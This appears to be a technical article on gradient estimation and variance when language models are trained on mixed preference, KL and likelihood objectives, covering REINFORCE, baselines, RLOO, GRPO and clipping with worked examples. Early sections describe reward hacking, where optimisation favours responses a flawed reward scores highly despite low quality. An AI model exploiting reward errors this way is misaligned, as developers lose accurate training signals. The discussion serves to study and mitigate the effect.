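# Gradient estimation and variance when language models are trained on mixed preference and likelihood objectives

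## The combined objective and its gradients

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first pretrain the model to predict a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, answer correctly or avoid certain outputs. This later training can use scores for responses the model generates, or fixed pieces of text, such as answers by a human writer, that the model should learn to make more probable. Many training runs use both and add them into a single objective.

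Training then moves the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, in small steps along the gradient of that objective, which is the list of its derivatives with respect to each weight. This gradient is the sum of the gradients of the objective's two parts. In practice, developers cannot compute the gradient of the score part exactly, so they estimate it from sampled responses. The estimate is noisy, and its size can be quite different from that of the other part's gradient.

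In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (RL), the model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The general objective, which training maximises, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x))\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim F}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x)\big].$$

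The first term is the expected preference score, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from a collection $D$ and responses that the policy samples. The score $r(x,y)$ may come from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons of responses. It may also come from an AI judge, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), or from a rule such as "the final answer is correct", in which case it is called a verifiable reward.

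The second term subtracts a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The forward KL averages over the reference model's samples instead. The divergence is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every response.

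The third term is the average log-probability of fixed text from a collection $F$, with weight $\lambda$. Its negative is the likelihood loss, also called negative log-likelihood (NLL), supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss or, when the text comes from pretraining, PTX loss. For ordinary documents, the prompt $x$ is empty.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used all three terms to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3; their $\gamma$ is the $\lambda$ here. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many recent runs on verifiable rewards also drop the KL penalty. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, survey a growing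 number of methods that instead add a likelihood loss back into RL.

### Reasons for the second and third terms

The KL penalty exists because a preference score measures quality imperfectly. In the InstructGPT project, human labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also split the labellers into groups and trained reward models on data from some of the groups. The models predicted the choices of those same labellers 72.4% of the time, and of labellers in the group left out 69.6% of the time. Optimisation moves probability towards the responses that score highest, including those that score highly by mistake, so these errors matter more than they would if they were spread evenly.

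*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a model assigns three responses probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward looks informative on ordinary samples because it ranks the first common response above the second, but it gives the highest score to the third, which is both rare and the worst. Maximising this reward alone lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.4. With a KL penalty added to the objective, the best policy has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$, it puts about 77% on the first response and 4% on the third, for an average quality of 0.82.

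The same rise and fall appears in trained models. Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised against a second model that imitated it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the gold score first rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without sampling or a separate reward model, also degrades in a similar way at high KL, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

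A small divergence doesn't guarantee a good policy either, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves regardless of whether the movement improves it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333, and the logged KL never exceeded 0.01. (GRPO code usually computes KL per token, so the figure for a whole response could be much larger.) Eighty-four examples is a small sample, but on a pool of 320 questions, the model at the end of training got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

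The likelihood term, by contrast, is meant to preserve abilities that preference training erodes. Ouyang and colleagues found that RL on human preferences lowered GPT-3's performance on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and French-to-English translation. They called this drop an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in gradients that raise the log-probability of pretraining text.

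Likelihood training does not in general cause less forgetting than RL. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares RL with SFT at similar performance on a new task and finds that RL consistently forgets less. It also finds that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also finds less forgetting with RL, in one 3-billion-parameter model that learned scientific question answering, but reports that KL on outputs does not fully predict the forgetting. In a toy model with Gaussian distributions, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) shows that likelihood training preserves more when the starting policy has a single peak, as one might expect because it spreads probability over everything in the data. The result can reverse when the starting policy has several peaks, as a language model presumably does.

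These findings are compatible with InstructGPT's remedy because the effect on forgetting depends on what $F$ contains. Training on pretraining text rehearses old skills, while training on demonstrations of a new task teaches that task and can cause forgetting. Developers still add demonstrations because RL can only reinforce responses that the policy already samples occasionally, and a demonstration can show it a response it would almost never produce.

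### Two kinds of gradient

The likelihood gradient is the easy one. The collection $F$ does not depend on the weights, so the derivative passes straight through the average:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x)\big].$$

To compute the likelihood gradient, one runs the given text through the model, sums the log probabilities of its tokens, and differentiates the sum. This requires no sampling from the policy, so the gradient is fixed for a given batch and set of weights, and the only noise comes from which examples are in the batch.

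The reward gradient has no such shortcut. A change in the weights does not alter the score of any particular response; it alters how often the policy produces that response. The dependence on $\theta$ sits in the distribution under the average, and the average runs over every possible response, far too many to enumerate. For one prompt, write it as a sum and use the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is the ordinary rule for the derivative of a logarithm, rearranged:

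$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x).$$

The last expression is again an average over the policy's own responses, this time of $r\,\nabla\log\pi$, so we can estimate it by sampling a response, scoring it, and multiplying the score by the gradient of the response's log-probability. This method is called the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, trace it through several fields, under names such as the likelihood-ratio method. The scorer can be a black box because the formula never differentiates $r$. The main alternative, the pathwise estimator, often has lower variance, but it needs a differentiable path from the weights through the sample to the score, which text does not provide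 because its tokens are discrete.

Two additions follow at once. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own samples is zero, so one can subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on the sampled response, from the reward without changing the mean of the estimate. And the KL penalty, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues derive in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), enters the true gradient as a correction to the reward, though estimating it brings complications of its own. The full gradient is then

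$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(r-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x)\big].$$

Both terms contain the gradient of a log-probability, multiplied by a number that Wang and colleagues call the gradient coefficient. For fixed text, the coefficient is a constant 1 before weighting by $\lambda$. For sampled text, it is the penalised reward, which can be large or small, positive or negative. The terms also differ in where their text comes from, and this difference introduces most of the noise.

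### Variance and bias

An estimate $\hat g$ of a gradient varies from one random batch to the next. Its variance is its average squared distance from its own mean, $\mathbb{E}\|\hat g-\mathbb{E}\hat g\|^2$. Its bias is the difference between that mean and the gradient of the stated objective, $\mathbb{E}\hat g-\nabla J$. Averaging $N$ independent estimates divides the variance by $N$, and the typical distance from the mean by $\sqrt N$, but leaves the bias unchanged because the average has the same mean as each estimate.

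Five things contribute to the variance of a combined gradient: the prompts in the batch, the responses the policy samples, the length of those responses, the scorer, and the examples drawn from $F$.

Prompts matter more than their number suggests, because responses to one prompt are not independent draws from the whole problem. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, take a batch of $B$ responses with $m$ responses to each prompt and show that the covariance of the gradient is

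$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{w}+\frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{b},$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the spread among responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ the spread between prompts. The first part shrinks with the total number of responses, the second only with the number of distinct prompts. They checked this on a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed budget of responses. Eight responses to each prompt gave consistently noisier gradients than one response to each of eight times as many prompts, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains. Both arms used baselines from separate, precomputed responses, so the comparison isolates the choice of prompts. Real GRPO runs need several responses per prompt to compute a baseline at all.

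However, prompts with noisier gradients can also be more useful for training. According to *MMR1* (2025), with a suitable baseline, both the spread of a prompt's gradients and a lower bound on the expected improvement from training on it grow with the variance of its rewards. When the reward is 0 or 1, this variance is highest for prompts that the policy solves about half the time.

Sampling responses adds variance only to the reward gradient. Lambert attributes this gradient's high variance to the small number of responses that can be sampled in a training step, and notes that the variance is higher when rewards are sparse, with most samples scoring exactly 0 or 1 rather than close together.

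The variance of the gradient depends on response length because the gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens. If the tokens' contributions were uncorrelated and about equally noisy, variance would grow in proportion to length. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) assumes this and tests it on 128 responses by Qwen2.5-7B to a single mathematics question. In the attention matrices of the last layer, the squared deviation from the mean gradient grew roughly linearly with length. The exact formula for the variance, given in *COPC* (2026), also includes the covariances between every pair of tokens' contributions. There is no general reason for these to be zero, since all the tokens of a response usually share one reward.

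GRPO divides each response's gradient by its length so that long responses do not dominate. This common way of reducing variance can introduce bias. He et al. calculate that it multiplies the expected gradient by the average of one over the length, so updates shrink as responses grow longer over training. Their alternative also gives long responses less weight but keeps the sum of the weights fixed, so updates do not shrink in this way. Both calculations assume that a response's gradient has the same mean whatever its length. If longer responses are wrong more often, for example, weighting by length changes the direction of the gradient as well as its size, and the alternative is also biased.

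The scorer can also add noise, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) makes this point even for verifiers, the programs that check answers. An AI judge that gives the same response a 6 on one call and an 8 on the next adds variance, which averaging reduces. A reward model that always overrates long answers adds no variance. It also adds no bias in the sense defined above, because the stated objective includes that reward model. The error is in the objective itself, so better gradient estimation will not reveal it.

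Of the five, only the draw of examples from $F$ affects the likelihood gradient. If the examples are independent of the sampled responses, the variance of the combined gradient is the variance of the preference gradient plus $\lambda^2$ times the variance of the likelihood gradient.

### A two-response example

A policy with two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, illustrates the sizes of the gradients. A single logit $z$ determines both probabilities: $p=\pi(A)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\pi(B)=1-p$. This example uses $p=0.1$ and omits the KL penalty.

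The expected reward is $p$, so the true reward gradient with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)=0.09$. The score-function estimator estimates this gradient from samples. The derivative of $\log\pi(A)$ is $1-p=0.9$, so a sample of A, which occurs one time in ten, gives the estimate $1\times0.9=0.9$. A sample of B gives 0 because its reward is 0. The mean is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, so the estimator is unbiased. The variance is $0.1\times0.9^2-0.09^2=0.0729$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.27, three times the true gradient. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient, 0.009, takes $(0.27/0.009)^2=900$ independent samples. With eight samples, there is a 43% chance that none of them is A, which makes the estimated gradient exactly zero.

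Now suppose $F$ contains one demonstration, A. The likelihood gradient is the derivative of $\log\pi(A)$, which is 0.9, with no noise. Both gradients point the same way, and the likelihood gradient is ten times larger.

The factor of ten is $1/p$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues explain it in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) by rewriting the likelihood gradient as an average over the policy's own samples. In that form it is a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for an exact match with the demonstration and 0 otherwise, divided by the probability of the response. Here the match reward coincides with the true one, so the likelihood gradient is $0.09/0.1=0.9$. The ratio therefore changes as the policy learns:

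| Probability of A | True reward gradient | Standard deviation, one sample | Samples for 10% error | Likelihood gradient on A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 9,900 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 900 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Wu and colleagues say that dividing by probability produces excessively large gradients. In this example the likelihood gradient never exceeds 1, but its ratio to the reward gradient grows without limit as the probability falls. They multiply the loss on each token by that token's probability, which here would reduce the likelihood gradient from 0.9 to 0.09, equal to the reward gradient. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 15.7 points over the base model, compared with 2.1 points for ordinary SFT. It also reduces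 the gradient from any text to which the policy assigns low probability, where the policy could learn the most from a demonstration.

In a plain sum, with $\lambda=1$, the total gradient at $p=0.1$ is 0.99, and the likelihood term supplies 91% of it. The total looks stable because its standard deviation is only 0.27, but the reward term is as noisy as before, and nine in ten single-sample updates contain no information from the reward. Setting $\lambda=0.1$ makes the two terms equal in size, but rescaling the likelihood term does not reduce the noise in the reward term. The total falls to 0.18 while the standard deviation stays at 0.27, so an update from one sample is mostly noise. The terms also stay balanced only while $p$ is near 0.1. At $p=0.5$, the same $\lambda$ makes the likelihood term a fifth the size of the reward term.

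Implementations may either sum or average the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. For a 500-token response, the two results differ by a factor of 500, so values of $\lambda$ are not directly comparable between projects that use different conventions.

So far $\lambda$ has affected only the speed of learning, since both terms raise the probability of A. If the demonstration is B instead, its likelihood gradient is $-p=-0.1$, and the unweighted sum ($\lambda=1$) becomes $0.09-0.1=-0.01$, so the policy moves slowly away from the rewarded response. For any $\lambda$ the sum is $p(1-p-\lambda)$, which is zero at $p=1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.3$, exact training would settle at a 70% probability of A, and with $\lambda=1$ it would drive that probability towards zero.

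## Baselines that reduce the noise of the reward gradient

In the two-response example, a single sample gives a reward gradient whose standard deviation is three times its mean. More samples reduce this noise, but the model has to generate each one. Subtracting a baseline from the reward can also reduce the noise, often with much less computation.

### Why a baseline adds no bias

Let $b$ be a number that does not depend on the sampled response. Its contribution to the average gradient for one prompt is

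$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The same is true of the next token's probabilities given the text before it. A token's baseline can therefore depend on all the preceding text without biasing the gradient, but not on the token itself or anything after it.

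Baselines do not help with the likelihood term. Fixed text does not come from the policy, so the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over $F$ is the likelihood gradient rather than zero. Subtracting $b$ from the coefficient of 1 would multiply that gradient by $1-b$, which has the same effect as using a smaller $\lambda$.

### The baseline with the least variance

In the example, A has reward 1 and probability 0.1, and B has reward 0. With a baseline $b$, a sample of A gives the estimate $0.9(1-b)$ and a sample of B gives $0.1b$. The mean is 0.09 for every $b$, and the standard deviation is $0.3\,|0.9-b|$, which is 0.27 without a baseline. Using the mean reward, 0.1, as the baseline reduces the standard deviation only to 0.24, even though it seems the natural choice. A baseline of 0.9 reduces it to zero, because both responses then give 0.09.

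To find the best baseline in general, write $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$. Since $b$ does not affect the mean, minimising the variance is the same as minimising the average squared length of the estimate, $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2\|s\|^2]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}.$$

This is an average reward that gives more weight to responses with larger gradients. In the example, A has weight $0.1\times0.9^2=0.081$ and B has weight $0.9\times0.1^2=0.009$, so $b^*=0.081/0.090=0.9$. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the result to earlier work on reinforcement learning that begins with Dayan in 1991.

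The mean reward is often described as the optimal baseline, for instance by Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. That is true if the size of a response's gradient is unrelated to its reward, but here it is not, and the mean can even make things worse:

| Probability of A | Standard deviation, no baseline | Standard deviation, mean reward as baseline | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
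| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.1 |

The example understates the benefit of subtracting the mean, though, because with a reward of 0 for B the mean reward is already close to 0. If A scored 11 and B scored 10, the standard deviation at $p=0.1$ would be 3.27 without a baseline and still 0.24 with the mean. Reward models have an arbitrary zero point, so subtracting the mean matters much more for them. The example also overstates the benefit of the best baseline, because it has only one weight and two responses. In a model with billions of weights, no single number can make every sampled gradient equal.

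Computing $b^*$ for a large model is difficult because it requires the gradient norm of each response. Training code normally runs one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) over many responses and gets only the sum of their gradients. Getting separate norms requires a backward pass for each response, or for each token if the baseline varies by token, and the norms are out of date after every model update.

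### Value models and group means

Common baselines therefore estimate the mean reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second network, called the value model or critic, to do this. The critic predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far, so each token gets its own baseline. Xu and Ding note that the critic is typically as large as the policy and call its training notoriously unstable.

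Even a poor critic adds no bias when it is used only as a baseline. But PPO usually also replaces part of the observed reward with the critic's predictions at later tokens, a technique called generalised advantage estimation. This reduces the variance further, but errors in the predictions then bias the gradient.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without a critic. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the mean reward of the other responses as each one's baseline:

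$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

Kool and colleagues described the method in a 2019 workshop paper, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to learning from human feedback in *Back to Basics* (2024), which replaced PPO with plain REINFORCE and treated a whole response as a single action.

RLOO is unbiased because the other responses are independent of the one in question. It needs at least two responses per prompt, which leaves room for fewer prompts in a batch, and Choi and colleagues found that fewer prompts make the gradient noisier. The baseline is also noisy, so with $G$ responses per prompt, the variance of the advantage is $G/(G-1)$ times what the exact mean reward would give, which is twice as much with two responses and 14% more with eight. ReMax, which is also unbiased, uses the reward of one extra response as its baseline.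 The policy generates that response by always choosing its most probable token.

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response's own reward, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_j r_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1G\sum_j(r_j-\bar r)^2.$$

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO from REINFORCE, setting aside clipping and the KL term. They point out that every token in a response gets the same advantage, so filler gets as much weight as the step that solved the problem.

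Including a response's own reward in the baseline breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the sample, but this does little harm. For $G$ responses, $r_i-\bar r$ is $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage, so the reward gradient shrinks but keeps its direction. It shrinks by an eighth with eight responses, as if $\lambda$ were 8/7 as large, and by half with two.

The shrinkage also explains why the group mean appears less noisy than RLOO. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculate the variance for a prompt with success rate $p$ and $n$ responses. It is proportional to $p(1-p)(n-1)/n^2$ with the group mean and to $p(1-p)/(n-1)$ with RLOO. The ratio of the first to the second is $((n-1)/n)^2$, which is what shrinking the whole estimate by a factor of $(n-1)/n$ would produce. Their calculation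 replaces each gradient with its norm and assumes that norms and rewards are uncorrelated, which they support with a statistical test. Under this assumption the mean reward is the best baseline, so the formulas can't be used to estimate how much a better one would reduce the variance.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Division by $\sigma$ has a larger effect, because it changes how much each prompt counts. For rewards of 0 and 1, *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) gives the advantages as $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ for a correct response and $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$ for an incorrect one, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of correct responses in the group. Without the division, the group's gradient is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ times the difference between the average $s$ of the correct responses and that of the incorrect ones. The division changes this factor to $\sqrt{\hat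 p(1-\hat p)}$, which is larger, and the increase is proportionally greatest when almost all the responses are right or almost all are wrong.

In very large groups, dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies a prompt's expected gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct response. The result is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so GRPO does not maximise the average reward. The effect is milder in small groups, because a group with no correct response contributes nothing. As $p$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ for a group of $G$ responses, or 2.65 for eight responses.

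In a mixed objective, switching from RLOO to GRPO with the same $\lambda$ changes the relative weight of the likelihood term by a factor that varies between prompts. In the two-response example with groups of eight, the average reward gradient at $p=0.1$ is 0.09 with RLOO and 0.21 with GRPO. The likelihood gradient on A is then ten times as large as the reward gradient with RLOO and about four times as large with GRPO, so the switch more than halves the likelihood term's relative weight on such a prompt.

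The division also removes the scale of the rewards. If a judge scores seven responses 7.0 and one response 7.1, the higher-scored response gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven wrong ones. When a prompt's responses are about equally good, GRPO can thus amplify noise in the judge's scores into a full-sized update.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, RLOO and GRPO both give every response an advantage of zero, so any update for that prompt comes from the other terms of the objective. Xu and Ding avoid such groups by sampling one response per prompt and keeping a running estimate of each prompt's success rate from earlier rewards. They discount older results faster when the policy changes faster. The estimate predates the current sample, so using it as a baseline adds no bias. Sampling one response also removes the wait for the slowest response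 in a group, which made training 4.35 times faster in their simulation of long tasks with tools. With Qwen3-8B, their method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 points on five mathematics benchmarks. The method also normalises advantages over the whole batch and samples uncertain prompts more often, so the gain can't be attributed to the baseline alone.

### Reusing samples: importance ratios and clipping

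Generating responses is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the responses come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and are off-policy. Weighting each response by its importance ratio corrects for this:

$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}.$$

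A response that the current policy produces twice as often as the old one counts double, and the mean gradient is again correct.

The variance of this ratio grows exponentially with response length. Under the old policy, each token's ratio has mean 1. If its variance is $v$ whatever text came before, its mean square is $1+v$, and the product over $T$ tokens has mean square $(1+v)^T$ and variance $(1+v)^T-1$. If token ratios typically differ from 1 by 10%, $v$ is 0.01, and the ratio for a whole response has a standard deviation of 1.3 at 100 tokens and 12 at 500. The usual measure of effective sample size divides the number of samples by $(1+v)^T$, so a thousand responses of 500 tokens are equivalent to about seven on-policy ones.

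PPO and GRPO avoid multiplying the token ratios together by weighting each token only by its own ratio. This stops the variance from compounding but biases the gradient, because the weights leave out how the probability of the preceding text has changed. GSPO, a later variant, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which also biases the gradient. Truncated importance sampling instead caps large ratios.

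PPO also clips the ratios. For each token, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. The effect depends on the sign of the advantage. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13 has a ratio of 1.3. If its advantage is positive, the objective is flat at that point and the token contributes no gradient, so this batch stops pushing it up. If its advantage is negative, the gradient remains and pushes the token back down. GRPO uses the same rule.

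Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but it biases the gradient by dropping some of its terms. It also invalidates the proof that baselines add no bias. The baseline terms cancel only when every response is included with its correct weight, and under clipping the baseline affects which tokens are dropped, because the sign of the advantage depends on it. A likelihood loss on fixed text is not clipped, so in a mixed objective it can move token ratios past the clipping range and remove part of the reward gradient.

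Importance ratios also change which baseline is best. Li, Lan and Qi find that the variance of the weighted reward is lowest when the baseline is approximately the mean reward plus twice the covariance between the reward and the log of the ratio. In their runs this covariance rose to 0.066 for Qwen3-4B and 0.138 for Phi-4-mini, which would raise the baseline by 0.13 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report 25–35% less gradient variance. However, the formula leaves out gradient norms, which account for the difference between 0.1 and 0.9 in the two-response example.

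### Two tests of the optimal baseline

Both of the following experiments tried to get closer to $b^*$ when training models on mathematics with verifiable rewards.

Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed true gradient norms with one extra backward pass per response. They used the weighted average of the other responses' rewards, minus the KL penalty, as the baseline. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 285 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The noise column below gives the variance of the gradient divided by its squared true length, in units of 10,000:

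| Method | Noise | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.74 | 81.05 | 69.40 | not reported |
| ReMax | 1.63 | 82.41 | 70.80 | 39 |
| RLOO | 1.67 | 83.93 | 70.60 | 40 |
| GRPO | 1.43 | 85.60 | 70.20 | 39 |
| Gradient-weighted baseline | 1.34 | 85.90 | 71.80 | 67 |

The new baseline was the least noisy and the most accurate, but by small margins. It had 20% less noise than RLOO and 6% less than GRPO, and it took 1.7 times as long per step. If time grows in proportion to the number of prompts, GRPO could use the extra 28 seconds to process 1.7 times as many prompts per step, which would cut its variance by about 40%. Comparing the methods over the same number of steps therefore favours the new baseline. All the methods were extremely noisy. Even if the 256 responses in a batch were independent, a noise figure of 13,400 would leave an error about seven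 times as large as the true gradient.

Li, Xu and colleagues avoid the extra backward pass. They estimate the squared gradient norm of each token from the policy's own probabilities, as

$$\hat w_t=1-2\,\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})+\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v|x,y_{<t})^2,$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is the exact squared norm with respect to the logits, the scores that the network turns into probabilities. It is close to zero for a token that the policy was almost certain to choose. In the two-response example, treated as a choice between two tokens, it gives 1.62 for A and 0.02 for B, the correct ratio of 81 to 1, and so recovers the best baseline of 0.9. In a real network, the estimate also relies on the assumption that gradients with respect to the weights are proportional to gradients with respect to the logits.

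Each token's baseline is then a weighted average of the group's rewards, where each response's weight is its sum of $\hat w$ up to that token. This is optimal only under further assumptions, for instance that gradients at different tokens point in similar directions. The average also includes the response's own reward, which biases the gradient estimate. With unequal weights, this bias does more than rescale the gradient, although it shrinks as the group grows.

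The experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base, trained to answer directly, and Qwen2.5-7B, trained to solve problems by running Python code over up to five turns. Both were trained with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. On AIME 2025, the direct model scored 30.3% with the new method, 25.3% with GRPO and 24.4% with RLOO. It scored 30.1% with a single weighted baseline for the whole response, so varying the baseline by token added little there, though it added four points on AIME 2024. The model using Python scored 41.5% on AIME 2024 with the new method and 27.6% with GRPO. Most of the competing runs with Python collapsed within about 100 steps, as the gradient norm surged and accuracy fell. Groups of four responses did about as well as groups of 32 and used roughly two-thirds fewer tokens.

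These gains are much larger than those Huang and colleagues reported, but the scores are each run's peak, and much of the difference comes from runs that collapsed. Li, Xu and colleagues also measure gradient variance with the same estimate $\hat w$ that defines their baseline, so the measurement is not an independent check. In 2025, Hao and colleagues had approximated the optimal baseline by weighting rewards by response length, assuming that longer responses have noisier gradients. But Li, Xu and colleagues found that longer responses within a group had smaller estimated gradient norms, and that baselines using length in place of $\hat w$ led to early collapse.

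### Noise or aggressive updates

Lower variance may not be the main reason baselines help. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits Mei and colleagues (2022) with showing that lower variance is neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence, and that baselines mainly control how aggressive the updates are.

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, with A still at a probability of 0.1. Without a baseline, a sample of B gives $-0.1$, which makes B more likely. Nine samples in ten are B, so the policy can settle on the worse response before it has sampled A often enough. With the mean reward of 1.1 as the baseline, a sample of B gives $+0.01$ and makes A slightly more likely. The baseline reverses the most common update but leaves the average gradient at 0.09.

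Garg and colleagues apply this idea to GRPO. A small group's mean falls below the true mean about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. With graded rewards, a wrong answer can also get a positive advantage because the others were worse, as happened with 18% of responses in one early batch. Their method, CoRPO, never lets the baseline fall below a threshold for correctness. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions was right. After training on code, CoRPO's average accuracy on mathematics was 61.7%, against 60.2% for GRPO, but its accuracy on code was 65.5%, against 67.1% for GRPO. After training on mathematics, CoRPO's gain over GRPO on code was only 0.2 points.

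A baseline threshold fixed in advance would not change the mean gradient, so any effect it had would support the view that baselines affect training in ways the gradient's mean and variance don't capture. CoRPO is a less clean test because it switches between the threshold and the group mean depending on the sampled rewards, which adds some bias. Raising the probability of the least bad answer is not an estimation error if the stated reward ranks that answer above the rest.

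The theoretical result also covers only the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient by how strongly each weight affects the policy's probabilities. Mei and colleagues show that estimators of this gradient can have unbounded variance, with or without a baseline. In the original example, with rewards of 1 and 0, the rescaling divides the gradient by $p(1-p)$, so a sample of A gives $1/p$, which is 10 at a probability of 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. The ordinary gradient for the same sample never exceeds 1.

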